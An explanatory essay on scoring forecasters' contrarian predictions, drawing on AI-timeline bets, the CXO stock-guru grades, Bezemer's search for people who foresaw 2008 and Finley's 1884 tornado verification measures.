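# How to score a forecaster's minority calls by hit rate, timing and calibration

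## What a minority call is and what can be scored

A minority call is a forecast that departs clearly from what most informed people expect at the time. When one comes true, people often start listening to the person who made it. The radio station WBAA (2012) recounted that after the 2008 financial crisis, it became popular to search the past for gloomy predictions that had come true. The practical problem is deciding how much weight to give the next unusual forecast from someone who was right when nearly everyone else was wrong.

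One correct call is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* discusses whether people who are right about one disputed question tend to be right about others, and a reader gave a good example in the comments. Aristotle proposed that there might be a continent around the South Pole. In 1814, after explorers had sailed further and further south without finding one, the navigator Matthew Flinders dismissed the idea. Aristotle was right, but Flinders arguably had better reasons. Another reader countered that true beliefs are still more likely than false ones to rest on evidence, which also seems correct. A hit should therefore raise one's opinion of a forecaster somewhat, by an amount that depends on everything else the forecaster has said.

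In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky (2009) suggested that some people are contrarian by habit, so that one unusual belief of theirs predicts others. A smaller group among them holds an unusual belief because they worked through the question. An outsider who sees only the belief can't tell which kind of person holds it. Yudkowsky proposed starting with a few disputed questions that have certain answers, seeing who gets them right, and then looking at what else those people believe. But such questions are hard to find. One of his certain answers was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and a commenter asked how that could be certain when people who understood the mathematics still disagreed.

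Forecasts are easier to score than other opinions because their outcomes eventually become known, but a scorer must still decide which forecasts to count. Slate Star Codex suggested ignoring every opinion on which a person agrees with the experts, and adding or subtracting points only where the person disagrees with them. Someone who always follows expert opinion will usually do well, but their record doesn't show how good their own judgement is. To apply the rule, a scorer must specify which experts to use and the date on which to take their opinion.

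### Minority against whom, and when

The consensus is the probability or date that a named reference group, market or survey gives on the day of the call. A forecast counts as a minority call if it differs from that consensus by at least a margin the scorer sets in advance. The worked example below uses 20 percentage points.

A minority call can be identified only if the group it is compared with is named. Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records a disagreement between the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, which would put Christiano in the minority. Christiano guessed that most academics in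 AI would take his side, but he wasn't sure, and he admitted that this doubt made him uneasy about the bet. If a minority call must differ from the comparison forecast by 20 percentage points, neither man made one relative to the other, because their forecasts were 8 points apart.

Another commenter put the chance at 30%. Whether that is a minority call, and in which direction, depends on which forecast is taken as the consensus. In the same year the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament for domain experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%. Compared with either group, 30% is a minority call on the high side. But a market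 on much the same question had opened on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, and one trader reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%. The 30% forecast is a minority call on the low side if the consensus is taken as 58%, and not a minority call if it is taken as 40%.

A forecaster who can choose the reference group after the event can nearly always find one that makes him or her look brave. The Manifold figure is also a poor guide to what informed people think, because one person can move the price by 18 points. It is better to use a group whose members answered separately, and to keep different groups apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel does both. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public all face questions about the long-run capabilities of AI, so a later scorer can use any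 of the three groups, provided the group is chosen before the event.

Whether a forecast is a minority call also depends on when it was made. In July 2025, after news that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard, the Manifold market on an AI gold medal jumped to 93%. Anyone who forecast a gold medal that week was agreeing with the crowd, even if they had held the same view since 2021. If they stated that view earlier, the earlier statement is the one to score, against the consensus at the time.

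A margin in percentage points can miss substantial disagreements about unlikely events. Yudkowsky's 16% was double Christiano's 8%, yet the gap falls well short of 20 points. The margin also keeps sceptics from making minority calls on such events, because nobody can be 20 points below a consensus of 10%, however sure they are that nothing will happen. Sceptics can make minority calls only when the consensus probability is fairly high. A set of questions about dramatic events that few people expect will therefore give believers many chances and sceptics none, so a fair comparison of the two needs both kinds of question.

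### A minority call may be more likely to fail than to succeed

A minority call often claims only that an event is more likely than the consensus forecast implies, not that it will happen. Suppose the consensus gives an event 10% and a forecaster gives it 40%. The forecaster is 30 points above the consensus, well beyond the margin, but still thinks the event probably won't happen. If 40% is right, about six in ten such calls will fail. Listing those six failures doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong, and listing only the four successes is misleading because the forecaster thought each of those events was unlikely to happen.

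In the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance, so he too expected none, or at least was unwilling to claim more. Christiano nevertheless agreed beforehand that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability Christiano had, and one bit corresponds to a doubling. If there was no medal, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, since he had thought that outcome only slightly likelier than Yudkowsky had. Christiano first added that if Yudkowsky won, observers should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. He moved the remark to a footnote after a commenter objected that this was far too strong for a question neither man had studied for long.

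### Settled questions and base rates

A question is settled when people know its outcome and somebody has judged it against criteria written beforehand. The criteria nearly caused a problem for the Olympiad question. The original challenge required the developers to release their AI openly before the first day of the contest, and Yudkowsky thought a small practical obstacle like this could make a forecast fail even if it was right in substance. He restated his forecast to say that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. When the news came in July 2025, one commenter doubted that it yet met the terms of the bet, and another thought it met the restated version. The market later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

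One question about AI in mathematics also remains open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw how fast AI would advance in the subject. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In September 2026 an AI apparently solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a handful of famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar award. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, already counts this against the leading forecasters, who had given it a 5% chance for the year. But Todd notes that nobody has formally validated the proof and that doing so could take several years. Until then, the question "will an AI solve a Millennium problem in 2026?" can't count for or against any forecaster. The question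 "will a company announce a solution?" would be easier to settle.

The base rate is how often events of the kind in question happen. MacKay (2025) gives a weather example in *Who has the best probabilities?* Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster can say "10%" every morning without using any other information. Other forecasters should do better than this, but even those with elaborate methods don't always succeed. The institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to outperform a simple rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur.

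Consensus and base rate are easy to confuse because they are often close. The base rate is a frequency, while the consensus is an opinion that may differ from it for good or bad reasons. A scorer can calculate the base rate of rain from years of records. For an event without precedent, such as the first Olympiad gold for an AI, someone must first decide which past events are similar enough to count, and reasonable people will choose differently. The consensus is then the firmer standard for comparison, if only because the scorer can look it up.

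### Three things to find out

With these terms defined, we can replace the vague question of whether to trust a forecaster with three answerable ones: how often do their minority calls come true, do they come true when predicted, and was the stated confidence right?

The same person can score differently on hit rate and timing. Todd, looking back over 18 months of AI progress, found that company leaders were broadly right about what would happen but less reliable about when. They were mostly a little too optimistic, and a listener who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. How much this error matters depends on how the forecast is used, and it might be serious for an investor with a loan due in a year.

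Confidence is harder to judge from a single case. Slate Star Codex gives the example of Alice, who puts the chance that the Greek economy will collapse at 90%, and Bob, who has the same information and puts it at 80%. If the economy collapses, both look right, and if it doesn't, both look wrong. Across 100 similar questions, about 90 collapses would support Alice's estimate and about 80 would support Bob's.

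An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI will arrive, so it combines timing and confidence, and a single year can't fully describe it. One such level is transformative AI, which Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage, defines as AI able to replace people at most cognitive tasks. The report treats the term as roughly equivalent to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, became known for the year in its title, but Todd points out that it described the most likely course of events, not the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is exactly as likely as not. A distribution with a long tail can peak in 2027 and have its median years later. The forecasting company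 FutureSearch, which compared how several researchers' timelines had moved, remarked that most conventionally famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do generally don't update them.

### A worked example

Real records are messy, so this example uses an invented one in which everything is known. It contains 100 settled yes/no questions, each about whether some unusual event will happen within a stated period. Ten of the events happen. The consensus gives every event a 10% probability, which matches the base rate but doesn't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't.

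Three people forecast the same 100 questions. The selective forecaster picks out the 20 that look most likely, gives each of them 40%, and gives the other 80 2.5% each. The overconfident forecaster picks the same 20 but gives each of them 90%. The constant alarmist, who predicts the dramatic event every time, gives 90% to all 100.

| Forecaster | Questions | Stated probability | Events that happened | Minority calls? |
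|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All 100 | 10% | 10 | None, by definition |
| Selective forecaster | 20 picked | 40% | 8 | Yes, 30 points above |
| Selective forecaster | Other 80 | 2.5% | 2 | No, 7.5 points below |
| Overconfident forecaster | Same 20 | 90% | 8 | Yes, 80 points above |
| Overconfident forecaster | Other 80 | 2.5% | 2 | No, 7.5 points below |
| Constant alarmist | All 100 | 90% | 10 | Yes, 80 points above |

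The selective and the overconfident forecaster therefore make 20 minority calls each, on the same questions with the same outcomes, and differ only in how sure they claim to be. The constant alarmist makes 100. A real alarmist can be harder to score. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 essay, describes a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can predict when, and claims credit after every fall in the market. That pundit never states a probability or a date, so there would be nothing to enter in the table. The alarmist in the example gives a probability each time and has called all ten of the events that happened.

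## Building a record that can be scored

In the worked example, every forecast has a probability and every question has a clear outcome. Real forecasters leave behind articles, interviews and newsletters, which someone has to turn into a list of claims before calculating any scores. A scorer who decides how to do this after looking at the outcomes can make almost anyone look good, so the scorer has to set the rules beforehand.

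### Collecting every forecast

The scorer should choose a period and a set of sources, such as everything a person published in one newsletter over eight years, and record every forecast found there. Memory is a poor substitute because people mostly remember the forecasts that came true. Forecasters seldom provide a full record themselves. In *Checking In With The ‘Gurudex’*, Swedroe quotes the financial columnist Jason Zweig, who thought no analyst would ever publish a complete list of past forecasts with the mistakes left in.

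For *Guru Grades*, CXO Advisory, an investment research firm in Virginia, collected 6,582 forecasts of the US stock market by 68 public commentators between 2005 and 2012. It used only forecasts that anyone could read free on the web, and it looked for dated archives that nobody had filtered afterwards. Regular readers of a public archive would probably notice if the author deleted a bad call. As a rule of thumb, the firm wanted at least 20 reasonably independent forecasts per person, spread over at least two years, though three of the 68 had fewer than 20. It also warned that journalists may start quoting an expert after one dramatic success, in which case a record built from press quotations will tend to start with a hit.

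### What to write down

Each entry needs the claim in the forecaster's words, the date it was made, the deadline, the stated confidence and the consensus on that day. It also needs a one-sentence description of what would count as the claim coming true.

A forecast's score can depend on the criterion used, as one by the American economist Dean Baker shows. In November 2006 Baker wrote that the weak housing market was likely to push the United States into recession in 2007, and that the economy would shrink by 0.7% over the year. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, a search for people who had foreseen the 2008 financial crisis, called this "only slightly premature". The recession officially began in December 2007, but the economy still grew by 2% over the year. Baker was right if the criterion is that a recession starts by the end of 2007, but wrong if it is that output falls over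 the year, and his growth forecast was off by 2.7 percentage points. It is fairest to enter two claims, one about the recession and one about output, and to mark the first as a hit and the second as a miss.

The consensus can be just as hard to establish. In December 2006 *USA Today* reported that most economists expected growth and a handful expected a recession led by housing. That puts Baker in the minority, but it doesn't show how far his forecast was from the consensus. Bezemer found a better comparison for Wynne Godley, an economist at the Levy Economics Institute. In January 2007 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US legislature, projected average growth of 2.85% a year from 2007 to 2010. In April Godley predicted that growth would slow almost to zero by 2008. A scorer can measure this gap because a named body had forecast the same quantity three months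 earlier.

### Words in place of numbers

Baker said "likely", and many public forecasters use similar words. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) points out that some words, such as "could", fit any outcome. A scorer should leave statements that rely on those words out of the hit rate and note how many there were.

"Likely" commits a writer to something, but readers disagree about how much. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writer had in mind. The intelligence agencies have an official range for each phrase, and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. The match between an answer and the official range is their overlap divided by the total span they cover. An answer of 1–15% overlaps the official range by 10 points out of a span of 19, a match of 53%.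 The average match was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets beside the phrase. A link to a table of ranges made little difference.

Professionals also differ in what they mean by "likely". *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took the word to mean 50% or less, and the lowest answer was 8%. This is possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to them. Someone who calls a financial crisis "likely" may similarly mean only that it is much more likely than usual.

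A scorer can choose an official scale in advance for converting words into probabilities, but the scales differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% for the UN's climate panel. These differences may not matter for identifying minority calls. If the consensus is 10%, for example, "likely" is more than 20 points higher on all three scales. The differences matter more for calibration, because 60% and 90% are very different claims, so the scorer should record the whole range and check whether the result changes from one end to the other.

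"Possible" is harder to score, and I would be reckless to assign it a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies covering 52 expressions. Different groups of people broadly agreed on what most of the expressions meant, but not on "possible".

 

A scorer can also leave words such as "likely" as they are instead of converting them to numbers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which found that one person tends to use such words consistently, although people differ widely from one another. A scorer can therefore count how often a forecaster's "likely" claims came true. This gives a hit rate for the word but can't show whether the forecaster was overconfident, because there is no stated number to compare it with. Other studies cited in the paper dispute that each person uses these words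 consistently, because a word's meaning can shift with context.

Language models could read thousands of old articles quickly, but they can distort what forecasters meant. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 expressions and found that models often attach much less uncertainty to words such as "possible" than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier evidence that a model's reading of a probability word depends partly on whether the model already treats the statement as true, which is a serious fault when grading unusual claims.

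As with vague probabilities, the scorer should decide what vague dates such as "soon" or "within years" mean before looking at the outcome, then check whether a shorter or longer deadline would change the verdict. The section on timing below discusses how much credit a loosely dated call deserves.

### Repeated, conditional and withdrawn claims

Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, predicted much the same collapse in the US housing market in July, August and September 2006. It is better to count these as one claim, dated from its first appearance, because counting three hits would reward him for publishing every month. A later version counts as a new claim only if it has a new deadline or a clearly different level of confidence. Someone who warns every January of a crash that year therefore makes a new claim each time, and the scorer has to settle all of them.

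CXO Advisory's *Reclama from Jason Kelly* reproduces complaints from a forecaster the firm graded, along with its answers. In October 2007 Kelly asked CXO to count more of his recent optimistic articles. CXO declined because he was publishing more than once a week, and forecasts for the next several months made a few days apart mostly test the same market movements. It counted at most one a week from him and suspected that even this was too many.

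A conditional claim, such as "if interest rates rise, house prices will fall", applies only if the condition is met. If rates don't rise, the scorer should mark the claim void and keep it on the list. A forecaster with many void claims has taken fewer risks than the number of forecasts suggests.

Withdrawn claims should stay in the record with their original deadlines, and the change of mind should get its own entry. Otherwise a forecaster can end a forecast when it happens to be right. On 29 August 2007 Kelly advised readers to keep waiting for lower prices, and on 10 September he turned optimistic. The market had fallen by 0.82% in between, so he considered the first call a success, but over the 21 trading days after the first call the market rose by 4.3%.

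### Deciding whether a forecast came true

The judges who settle the claims should see the wording, the criteria and the evidence, but not the author's name. Two judges working separately are better than one, and the scorer should report how often they agree. A judge may still recognise a famous prediction, but hiding the name takes little effort.

CXO didn't do this. Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* reported that the firm's founder, Steve LeCompte, gathered the forecasts alone, and CXO itself listed hostility towards gurus as a possible reason for their low marks. But it published its grades so that anyone could challenge them, and Kelly did so repeatedly between 2006 and 2009. The firm rejected most of his requests, but it changed one failure to a neutral grade and postponed its verdict on another forecast, while forecasters who never wrote in had no grades reconsidered.

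Vague forecasts are hard to grade, as a dispute between Kelly and CXO shows. On 5 May 2009 Kelly wrote that he was "pulling money off the table". The market was 10.9% higher after 63 trading days, and CXO marked the call wrong. Kelly pointed to four dips below the level at which he had advised selling. CXO replied that the market had also been above that level several times, and it let the grade stand. Both sides could find days that supported their case because Kelly had named neither a price nor a date for buying back.

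### Bezemer's search for people who foresaw 2008

Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, wanted to test the common claim that nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. He was aware of what he called the "stopped clock syndrome". A stopped clock is right twice a day, and if enough commentators guess, someone will have predicted almost anything. People then repeat the lucky guesses and forget the others.

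He therefore set four conditions. Analysts had to explain how they reached their conclusion. They had to go beyond predicting a fall in property prices and explain how it would lead to a recession. They had to have made the prediction themselves, in public, so someone else's claim that they had made it didn't count. And the prediction had to include some indication of timing.

These conditions excluded some well-known people. John Talbott, a former investment banker, had written two books about the housing bubble but hadn't analysed its wider effects. The economist Raghuram Rajan had warned in 2005 about the incentives in financial markets, and Claudio Borio had warned in 2004 that funding could dry up, but neither said when trouble might come. Twelve people met all the conditions: Baker, Godley, Richebächer, Fred Harrison, Michael Hudson, Eric Janszen, Stephen Keen, Jakob Brøchner Madsen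 and his student Jens Kjaer Sørensen, Nouriel Roubini, Peter Schiff and Robert Shiller.

Some of their forecasts were exact. Harrison, a British commentator, expected the property market to turn at the end of 2007 or in early 2008, and British house prices began to collapse in November 2007. Others were much looser. In September 2001 Richebächer wrote that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future" and cause a deep recession. House prices turned about five years later, and the recession began more than six years later. Madsen said in 2003 that the worst recession since the Second World War was coming, but the Danish economy was still growing by 3.3% in 2006 and didn't contract until 2008. Shiller wrote in 2006 of a "significant risk" of a very bad period and a "possible recession", which makes it hard to tell what probability he had in mind, or whether it was 20 points above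 anyone else's. Excluding Rajan for not giving a date looks harsh when forecasts this loose were included.

The larger gap is that Bezemer judged individual forecasts, not each forecaster's full record. His conditions exclude hearsay and the vaguest warnings, but someone who had predicted a crash every year since 1990 could meet all four. His profiles of the twelve mention earlier successes, including Harrison's forecast of the recessions of 1992 and Shiller's warning about technology shares, but don't list the crises each person predicted that never came. Without that list, nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for any of the twelve.

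Bezemer answered the charge of luck by arguing that successful forecasters who share a theory are less likely to have succeeded by chance, since people who guess at random will give all sorts of reasons. He found that the twelve forecasters tended to distinguish financial wealth from real assets and to worry about the debt that grew alongside financial wealth. Godley had gone furthest, with a model that tracked how the debts and savings of households, firms and government fit together. In his model, growth would falter when households borrowed less.

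The argument has some force. Godley's model described a mechanism, and events broadly followed it. But Bezemer included only people who explained how a housing slump would cause a recession. Most such explanations will involve debt and household spending, so some of the agreement he found comes from how he chose the twelve. The agreement was also fairly loose, since Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle in land prices, while Schiff and Richebächer belonged to the Austrian school of economics, which stresses saving and production.

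If a theory implies that growing debt must always end badly, everyone who holds it will predict a crisis in every boom, and they will all be right when one arrives. Bezemer's twelve successes would then be closer to one success than to twelve independent ones. To separate insight from luck, he would have needed to find everyone who used this kind of reasoning, including those who foresaw no crisis, and count their forecasts over several decades. His evidence is a good reason to test the theory on later booms, but it is a weak basis for deciding how far to trust any one of the twelve.

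### Grading 68 market forecasters

CXO's study counts failures, which Bezemer's does not. For each forecast, the firm compared the later return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its normal return over the same period. Without this comparison, optimists would be right often simply because shares usually rise. The firm took 4% as the normal six-month return, so an optimistic six-month forecast counted as wrong if the index rose by only 1%. The firm counted a forecast with both correct and incorrect parts once as right and once as wrong.

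On this basis, 46.9% of the forecasts were right. Averaging the forecasters' individual scores gives 47.4%. David Nassar scored highest, with 68.2% of his 44 forecasts right, and Robert Prechter scored lowest, with 20.8% of 24. Only eight forecasters reached 60%. CXO considered the group average much more reliable than the individual scores, many of which are based on small samples of overlapping forecasts.

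CXO gave every forecast equal weight, which Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, thought was a mistake. They took the firm's data and its verdicts and weighted each forecast in two ways. A forecast for up to a month, or with no time frame, got 0.25, and the weight rose in steps to 1 for forecasts beyond nine months. A specific forecast got 1 and a less specific one 0.5. The two weights were multiplied, and a forecaster's accuracy was the total weight of the correct forecasts divided by the total weight of all of them:

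$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct}} w_t w_s}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_t w_s}$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight for the time frame and $w_s$ the weight for specificity. A specific one-year forecast counts for 1, and a vague one-week forecast for 0.125. Someone with one correct forecast of the first type and eight wrong ones of the second would score 50%, despite being right only one time in nine. The weights reduce both the credit for a correct vague forecast and the penalty for a wrong one.

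Bailey and colleagues wrote a program to assign the weights by searching for keywords such as "soon". It classified about two-thirds of the forecasts as short-term or undated. Overall, 48% were correct, slightly more than in CXO's count, partly because Bailey's team counted neutral verdicts as correct. The weighted scores ranged from 17% to 79%, and the researchers concluded that some forecasters had done very well but most had done no better than chance.

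The new weights moved some forecasters far up or down the ranking. John Buckingham rose from 11th to first, with a score of 79% based on 17 forecasts. Igor Greenwald rose from 52nd to 21st, and James Oberweis fell from fifth to 18th. LeCompte, in *Guru Re-grades*, calculated that the average forecaster moved 4.6 places. Two teams can also disagree about how many forecasts a finished dataset contains. LeCompte noticed that the researchers had counted 6,627 forecasts where CXO had 6,582, and traced the difference to four forecasters.

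There is disagreement about whether long-range forecasts deserve extra weight. Bailey and colleagues argued that chance dominates in the short term, so success over a longer period shows more skill. CXO thought that long-range forecasts tend to beat short-range ones anyway, in which case the weights reward the easier task. The data don't give much support to either view. Forecasts beyond nine months made up 14.5% of the total and 13.9% of the correct ones. These shares imply that about 46% of the long-range forecasts were right, compared with 49% of the short-term and undated ones.

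The re-ranking uses the same verdicts as CXO, so it doesn't independently confirm CXO's results. If LeCompte misjudged a vague forecast, both rankings contain the error. The comparison does show that the group result hardly depends on the weights, while an individual's rank can depend on them heavily, especially if that person made only a few dozen forecasts.

CXO has since started a new tally. By 19 November 2026 it covered 1,206 predictions that 42 market commentators had made since 2022, and 41% of them were right. Over the same period, someone who always predicted that shares would rise would have been right 62% of the time.

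## Counting hits, misses and false alarms

CXO's percentages count only the forecasts that people made, so they leave out the market moves that a commentator failed to predict. To include those, a scorer needs a list of questions and must note for each one whether the forecaster called the event and whether it happened. This gives four possible combinations. In the worked example, the selective forecaster made 20 minority calls on 100 questions, and ten of the events happened:

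| | Event happened | Event didn't happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called | 8 hits | 12 false alarms | 20 |
| Not called | 2 misses | 78 correct silences | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The overconfident forecaster called the same 20 events, so the table is the same. The constant alarmist has ten hits and 90 false alarms. A useful comparison is a forecaster who never calls anything, who has ten misses and 90 correct silences.

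The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Selective or overconfident | Constant alarmist | Never calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Hits ÷ all calls | 40% | 10% | No calls to score |
| Detection rate | Hits ÷ events that happened | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms ÷ events that didn't happen | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| Percent correct | Hits and correct silences ÷ all questions | 86% | 10% | 90% |
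| Peirce skill score | Detection rate − false-alarm rate | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical success index | Hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0 |

The detection rate is misleading on its own, because the constant alarmist gets 100%. Percent correct is also misleading, because it ranks the person who never calls anything above the selective forecaster, who found eight of the ten events.

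These names vary between fields. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, uses "hit rate" to mean the detection rate, while Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, list it as a common name for percent correct. Stephenson also warns against confusing the false-alarm rate with the "false alarm ratio", the share of calls that failed. The selective forecaster has a false-alarm rate of 13% but a false alarm ratio of 60%, so it helps to check how any published figure was calculated.

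### Finley's tornado forecasts

Several of these measures come from an argument about tornadoes. In 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began an experiment in forecasting them. From March to May he studied the weather maps and stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

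| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%). In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. A letter in *Science* had already said in August that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could average 95% this way. The writer signed only as "G.", and Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects it was Gilbert but found nothing to confirm it.

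Finley could even have raised his percentage of correct forecasts by withdrawing about half his tornado warnings at random. Stephenson calculated that this would have left him with 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct forecasts of no tornado, making him right 97.4% of the time. His hit rate would have barely changed, from 28% to 27%, but his detection rate would have halved from 55% to 27%. A scorer who looked only at the hit rate would not notice that Finley had lost half his correct warnings.

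Finley did have some skill. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of the cases, so 100 forecasts made at random would have produced about two hits, and he had 28. Some of his false alarms may have been unreported tornadoes, since he thought his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts. Gilbert found the results encouraging, as the opening of his reply shows (Halbert 2021, *Library Series*). He objected only to treating a forecast of a rare event and a forecast of its absence as equally difficult.

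### How Gilbert and Peirce allowed for luck

Gilbert's first alternative to percent correct was to divide the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. This leaves out correct forecasts of no event, so a forecaster can't gain by never predicting the event. Finley scored 28 out of 123, or 0.23. Meteorologists reinvented the measure in 1949 and again in 1975, when they named it the critical success index.

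Gilbert wasn't satisfied with this index, because anyone who makes enough calls will get some hits by luck. He estimated the number of lucky hits by multiplying the number of calls by the share of cases in which the event happened. For Finley this is 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8. Gilbert then subtracted the lucky hits from both parts of the fraction:

$$\frac{28 - 1.8}{123 - 1.8} = 0.216$$

The correction is small for Finley because random tornado forecasts rarely succeed. In the worked example, it lowers the selective forecaster's score from 0.36 to 0.30. The constant alarmist's score falls from 0.10 to 0, because anyone who calls everything gets all ten hits without knowing anything.

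In November the logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed another solution. He imagined that an infallible witness answers a share $i$ of the questions, and that an ignorant witness answers the rest and says "yes" to a share $j$ of them at random. If an event is going to happen, the infallible witness always calls it and the ignorant witness sometimes does. If it isn't going to happen, only the ignorant witness can call it. This gives two equations:

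$$\text{detection rate} = i + (1-i)j$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = (1-i)j$$

Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate gives the Peirce skill score, which equals $i$, the share of questions that the infallible witness answered. Finley's was 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. The selective forecaster, who scores 0.67, has the same record as someone who knows the answer to two-thirds of the questions and says "yes" at random to 40% of the rest. The constant alarmist and the person who never calls anything both score 0, because neither distinguishes the events that will happen from those that won't.

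### Choosing a measure for minority calls

Ebert and Milne compared the scores that forecasters use for rare and severe events and concluded that only Peirce's is adequate. One of their reasons is that forecasters should fit their forecasts to the world, so a score should measure what share of the events the forecaster called. The hit rate instead measures what share of the calls came true. Peirce had imagined a prophet, but in 1885 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle compared scoring by the calls to consulting a Djinn, who makes the world match a forecast.

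The hit rate is still useful, even though this is a good argument about how to measure skill. Someone who has just heard a minority call wants to know how often that forecaster's calls come true, and the hit rate measures this. The detection rate doesn't, though even specialists sometimes confuse the two. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, puts the odds at about 45 to 1 that one of Finley's tornado forecasts would be a hit and not a false alarm, but only 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts were hits. The 45 is the ratio of the odds that he had forecast a tornado when one occurred (28 to 23) to the odds that he had forecast one when none did (72 to 2,680).

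Ebert and Milne also like the Peirce score because it penalises misses more than false alarms when events are rare. In the worked example, each miss lowers the score by 1/10 and each false alarm by 1/90, so one miss counts as much as nine false alarms. For Finley's forecasts the ratio is 54 to one. That may be reasonable for tornadoes, where a missed warning can lead to deaths. But the weights depend only on how rare the event is, and an investor who sells everything on a false alarm could lose nearly as much as one who misses a crash. Ebert and Milne accept that the weighting would be a fault if severe events were common.

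The Peirce score is also harder to use in practice because it requires a count of correct silences. Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, describes this problem for official tornado warnings, where someone must first define which of the many possible "no" cases to include. The count is even harder to make for public commentators, because nobody keeps a list of the disasters they didn't predict. If a scorer adds 900 far-fetched events to the worked example, and none of them happens or gets a call from the selective forecaster, that forecaster's false-alarm rate falls from 13% to 1.2% and the Peirce score rises from 0.67 to 0.79, though the forecaster has shown no more skill. The hit rate, the detection rate and the critical success index stay the same because they don't use correct silences. The scorer should therefore fix the list of questions in advance,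 or rely on these three measures, which are safer when there is no such list.

The critical success index depends too heavily on the base rate. The constant alarmist scores 0.10 in the worked example but would score 0.50 if half the events happened. The index is also a poor way to compare believers with sceptics, because it depends on which outcome counts as a hit. When the consensus gives an event 80% and a sceptic gives it 30%, the sceptic's minority call is a hit if the event doesn't happen. Gilbert found that the index for Finley's forecasts was 0.23 for tornadoes but 0.97 for their absence. The forecasts' Peirce score is 0.52 either way.

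Any of these measures can mislead when used to compare people who forecast different kinds of event. *Extremal Dependence Indices* reports that the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both shrink towards zero as the event becomes rarer. The Peirce score then shrinks too, so someone who forecasts world wars may score worse than an equally good forecaster of recessions.

The scores also depend on how strictly the scorer defines a hit. When a researcher named Curtis checked Finley's forecasts for June 1885, the critical success index was 0.21, but 0.40 when he included neighbouring districts. Calls that come true slightly early or late raise a similar problem, which the section on timing covers.

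In 1893, the German meteorologist Köppen thought that reducing a prediction's worth to one number was almost as impossible as reducing a person's. He preferred to show the full table. Publishing all four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives) lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

### When is a hit rate good enough?

Even a hit rate of 40% can be very useful if false alarms do little harm and misses do a lot. Murphy quotes a writer named Nichols, who made this argument in 1890. Nichols wrote that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not be high enough to justify an ordinary weather forecast.

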